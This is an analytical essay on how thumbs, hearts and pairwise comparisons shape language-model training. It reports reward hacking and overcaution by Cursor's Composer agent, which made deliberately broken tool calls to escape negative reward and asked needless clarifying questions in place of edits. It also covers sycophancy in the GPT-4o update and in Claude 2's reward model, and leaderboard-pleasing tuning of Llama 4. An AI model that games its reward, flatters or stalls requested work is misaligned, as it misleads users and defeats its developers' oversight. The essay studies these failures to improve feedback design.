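Hypothetical bias is the gap between what people say they would pay for something and what they pay when the money is real. Meta-analyses show that people overstate what they would pay, but estimates of how much differ. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2019), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies and found an average overstatement of 21%. *Factors Explaining the Hypothetical Bias* covers 87 studies and reports stated values twice as high as real ones. In *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 50 papers, the average ratio of stated to real values is 3.2. A few extreme results can raise such an average a lot. For example, nine studies with a ratio of 1.5 and one with a ratio of 18 would average 3.15.

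Schmidt and Bijmolt found that people overstate what they would pay by more for expensive products and specialty goods. This can change how products rank, which wouldn't happen if everyone overstated everything by the same factor. Suppose people would pay $30 for a kettle and $28 for a signed print, but overstate the kettle's price by 10% and the print's by 30%. A survey would then rank the print above the kettle, at about $36 to $33.

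Asking people to choose doesn't remove hypothetical bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt compared direct methods, in which people state a price, with indirect methods, which infer the price from other answers, such as choices between products. The indirect methods overstated real prices by significantly more, although marketing researchers usually assume they are more accurate. A rater who picks the better of two responses rarely has to use it. Hypothetical bias is therefore a reason to prefer labels with consequences, such as whether a programmer keeps the code, but it isn't a reason to prefer comparisons.

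Acquiescence is the tendency to say yes to a question regardless of its content. Survey researchers detect it by asking some people the opposite question. Suppose 20% of raters say yes to anything, and the other 80% would accept a response 60% of the time. Then 68% say yes when asked "Is this acceptable?", and 52% say yes when asked "Is this unacceptable?" The two figures add up to 120%, and the extra 20 points come from the raters who agree with everything, so a developer who asks both questions can subtract those points from each figure.

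Comparisons have an advantage over approval judgments in avoiding acquiescence, the tendency to say yes, because neither response is the "yes" answer. But acquiescence raises the acceptance rate of every response without changing their order, unless people agree more readily with some responses, such as confident ones, than with others.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made the model flatter users and encourage their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that when one user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea had potential. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

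The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI judged that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. It also said that user feedback sometimes favours agreeable responses and had probably amplified the shift. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a blunter internal conclusion that training had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

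Approval labels probably did contribute, but the evidence doesn't show how much. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. A weighted sum of rewards can produce this pattern. Suppose the main reward puts a frank response 1.0 ahead of a flattering one, while each of two new signals puts the flattering one 1.5 ahead. With 25% of the weight on one new signal, the frank response still leads:

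0.75 × 1.0 − 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.375

When the two signals each have a weight of 25%, the flattering response leads by 0.25. Testing each signal alone would not reveal this problem. To measure the effect of the thumbs ratings, OpenAI would need to train the same update without them, and neither of its two public accounts of the update mentions such a test.

It is unclear whether training on thumbs ratings was new. OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, presents the ratings as a regular part of its training, while its later account calls them an additional signal in this update. The flattery predated the update. OpenAI went back to its March version, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries count the March version among them.

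Comparisons didn't prevent the release. OpenAI's usual test on a small number of users included them, and the company says this test suggested that users liked the update, but it doesn't give separate results for each measure. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the update's responses and were more likely to come back daily. If those users' choices had instead supplied the reward, training might well have encouraged the same flattery.

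The warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said the model felt slightly off. Unlike users looking for help with their own ideas, they were judging the model's manner against the company's standards. They also spent longer with it. A thumbs-up and a side-by-side choice both record a reaction to one reply, and praise that pleases someone once may annoy them by the twentieth time. In its first account, OpenAI similarly blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

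### Hearts that come at the end of a conversation

Meta's experiment gives clearer evidence about approval, because the three versions of its chatbot differed only in the weight given to hearts. Han and colleagues had two reasons to trust hearts as a signal. New users whose share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher on the first day had 8% higher odds of still using the chatbot in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. Their reward model's predictions also had a correlation of 0.95 with the heart rates of ten earlier versions.

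The 28% rise in hearts under the largest weight came to about 280 more per million messages. The 9.7% gain from the smaller weight is much less certain, with a margin of error from under 1% to about 19%. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Responses became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, but hardly changed in length.

The side effects went beyond tone. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. One reply to a user's greeting said "It was nice chatting with you" and wished them a wonderful day. When a user typed gibberish, the most heavily trained version repeatedly said goodbye.

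In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get a heart. That doesn't mean that users liked being told goodbye. Suppose users leave a heart on 0.3% of messages that close a conversation and on 0.08% of other messages, whatever the wording. If 60% of messages with "bye" close a conversation, but only 10% of the rest do, the heart rates are:

- with "bye": 0.6 × 0.3% + 0.4 × 0.08% = 0.21%
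- without "bye": 0.1 × 0.3% + 0.9 × 0.08% = 0.10%

The word appears to double the rate although it has no effect. The reward model's input includes the conversation so far, but that doesn't always show whether the user was about to leave anyway.

This failure comes from the label format. Users decide when to leave a heart, so the label reflects both the quality of a response and when it appeared. In a comparison, both responses answer the same message, so the timing is the same for both. When someone has just said hello, a farewell would normally lose to a greeting. Han and colleagues suggest keeping the hearts but rewarding them only when a response also has a high helpfulness score. The label format does not explain the cheerful tone, which users also favour in comparisons.

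### A coding agent that avoided judgment

Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions as often as every five hours. Composer uses tools to read files and run commands, and Cursor at first discarded training examples that contained a broken tool call. Jackson and colleagues report that Composer then learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could never receive a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures.

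In the second, subtler case, part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, so it learned to ask a clarifying question when an edit was risky. Some of these questions were useful, but nothing in the reward limited how often it asked, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor changed the reward.

If edits received the same rewards as Cursor Tab's suggestions and a question received 0, the agent should ask whenever an edit's chance of acceptance was below 25%. But a needless question delays someone who asked for finished work. If the developer gave each question a reward of −0.1 instead, the agent should ask only when the chance was below 15%.

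The label format was partly responsible for Composer's tricks. A reward for single responses needs a value for actions that no one judges, and if that value is 0, a model does better by avoiding judgment than by risking a penalty. A rater comparing the question or the broken call with a working edit would usually prefer the edit. But comparisons discourage the tricks only if developers keep all the pairs. Dropping every pair with a broken call would create the same loophole, so Composer's broken calls were due more to the filter than to the kind of label.

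Training on users' reactions still improved the agent. In a test on live users, edits that stayed in the code rose 2.3% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell 3.1%. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating easier to catch because they are trying to get something done, so each exploit works like a bug report. Their argument is plausible for code, which often fails visibly. It is less reassuring about flattery, since users liked the GPT-4o update when they tested it.

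### Flattery learned from comparisons

Comparison data can reward flattery too. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) analysed 15,000 pairs from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of comparisons made by crowdworkers for Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare the responses in each pair on 23 features, then used those features to predict which response the rater had chosen. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors. Truthfulness also raised a response's chance of being chosen, and no single feature changed that chance by more than about 6 percentage points.

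"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested the reward model behind Claude 2, an early Anthropic assistant, on 266 common misconceptions. The reward model scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. The comparison was partly unfair because the bare corrections gave no reasons. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the endorsement, but for the hardest misconceptions the endorsement still scored higher 45% of the time. Crowdworkers were also less reliable on harder misconceptions. They hadn't stated the misconceptions themselves, so they had no pride at stake and may just have found the wrong answers convincing.

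Optimizing for this reward had mixed effects. During training, Claude 2 became more likely to praise work that the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. But when the researchers used the reward model to pick the best of up to 32 responses from another model, the selected responses were less likely to repeat users' mistakes or adopt their wrong answers.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain when training makes flattery worse. In the formula for the best RLHF policy, a weaker drift penalty β gives rewards more influence. Suppose the starting model agrees with a user's false claim 30% of the time, all agreeing responses get one reward, and all corrections get another. The table shows how often the trained model agrees.

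| Reward for agreeing, minus reward for correcting | Strong penalty (β = 1) | Weak penalty (β = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | 41% | 76% |
| −0.5 | 21% | 5% |

A reward gap of 0.5 corresponds to raters who choose the agreeing response 62% of the time. Training can therefore turn raters' mild preference into a strong tendency in the model, but it reduces flattery when the gap favours corrections. Training cannot amplify agreement if the starting model never agrees with the false claim.

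Whether weak optimization increases or reduces flattery depends on the average log-odds of the raters' choices, not on how many pairs each side wins. Suppose nine agreeing responses each beat a correction 55% of the time, and a tenth, outrageous one beats it only 5% of the time. The log-odds are 0.20 for each of the nine and −2.94 for the tenth, so the average is −0.11. Weak optimization would therefore reduce flattery, even though raters usually prefer the agreeing response in nine of the ten pairs.

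Shapira and colleagues tested how often the gap favours flattery, using factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each question and scored them with public reward models. The agreeing responses had the higher average score on 30% to 40% of the prompts. When the researchers sampled more responses and kept the one with the highest score, flattery increased on those prompts and decreased on the others.

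The same mathematics applies to thumbs ratings, so a reward model trained on them would also amplify a preference for agreement. In this mechanism, the effect depends on whether the people who supply the labels favour agreement, not on the format of their labels. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but didn't test, that people favour agreement most when they judge replies to their own prompts, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to prefer the response that shares it.

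*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) provides some relevant evidence from three datasets of comparisons with different judges. An AI grader recorded whether each user's claim was valid and how strongly each response agreed with it. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the more agreeable response won, minus the percentage in which the less agreeable one won.

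| Dataset | Judges | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Users of the website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers asked to imagine they wrote the request | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The overall preference for agreement is weak. The two responses were equally agreeable in about half of the Chatbot Arena pairs. In the rest, the more agreeable response won 59% of the time, which corresponds to a quality gap of 0.36. Much of this preference was appropriate, because a good response should agree with a valid claim.

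The last column is more worrying. When users made a moral or personal claim that was wrong, Chatbot Arena's visitors clearly favoured the response that supported it, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the one that didn't. Both groups compared responses, so the label format can't explain the difference. The difference fits the conjecture about people who judge replies to their own prompts, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, models and instructions. HH-RLHF has a larger overall gap than Chatbot Arena, which the conjecture doesn't predict. A proper test would have the people who wrote the prompts and strangers judge the same pairs of responses.

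### The Llama 4 leaderboard dispute

Chatbot Arena ranks models on a public leaderboard using its visitors' choices, and developers compete for high positions. In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and promoted its leaderboard result, but that result came from a different version, which Meta called an experimental chat version. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version ranked second, while the standard version later ranked 32nd. Scores are often close together, so the difference in rank may exaggerate the difference in quality.

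LMArena, which runs the site, published more than 2,000 contests involving the experimental version, whose answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). Meta denied training its models on test questions. Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (reported in The Decoder, *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

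Length and formatting explain part of the high rank, since the experimental version fell from second place to fifth when LMArena adjusted the scores for them. Arena's *Sentiment Control* reports that responses with a very positive tone beat neutral ones 64% of the time, and that the experimental Maverick dropped when the site also adjusted for tone and emojis. These are correlations, and cheerful answers may be better in other ways. Still, visitors' comparisons appear to reward the same cheerfulness that Meta's chatbot learned from hearts. AI judges likewise favoured an assertive rewrite far more often in comparisons than in ratings, so comparing two responses does not stop judges from rewarding a pleasing style.

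Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test several versions of a model privately on Chatbot Arena, publish the best score and withdraw the rest. They identified 27 versions that Meta had tested this way before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and chance moves each score by about 10 points (one standard deviation), the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. The same would happen with any noisy score, including a thumbs-up rate, so the problem isn't specific to comparisons.

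Training on data from the site also helps. In one experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of this data in a model's training from 0% to 70%, and its win rate on Arena-Hard, a test based on the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model may have become more useful for these requests or just better at pleasing the judges, and the win rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

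### Separating the label from the judge

Meta's farewells and Composer's evasions depended on how the developers collected or scored labels on single responses. Flattery and cheerfulness appear under both formats, and the evidence links them more closely to users judging answers to their own requests than to either format. But most evidence about approval comes from users, while most evidence about comparisons in training comes from paid raters. A developer who sees that a model trained on users' thumbs ratings is more flattering than one trained on annotators' comparisons therefore can't tell whether the type of label or who gave it caused the difference.

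An experiment could separate the effect of the feedback format from the effect of who is judging. Researchers would collect prompts in which users make a mistaken claim, and write a frank response and a flattering one to each. Some users would give a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to one response, and others would compare the two. Paid raters would do the same tasks with the same responses. If users favoured the flattering response by 0.6 on the quality scale under both formats and paid raters favoured it by only 0.1, the difference would come from who is judging. If both groups favoured it by 0.6 when giving thumbs and by 0.1 when comparing, the difference would come from the format.

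Removing user feedback from the reward would lose useful information, even if users turned out to be the cause of the problem. Han and colleagues used heart reactions from users because trained annotators, who follow written guidelines, may not want what ordinary users want. Users also know things that annotators don't, such as whether the code ran or the advice suited their situation. OpenAI found that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so a developer could keep using thumbs-down ratings to find failures while giving less weight to praise. For prompts where users state an opinion or show their own work, the developer could use ratings from people who have no stake in the user being right.
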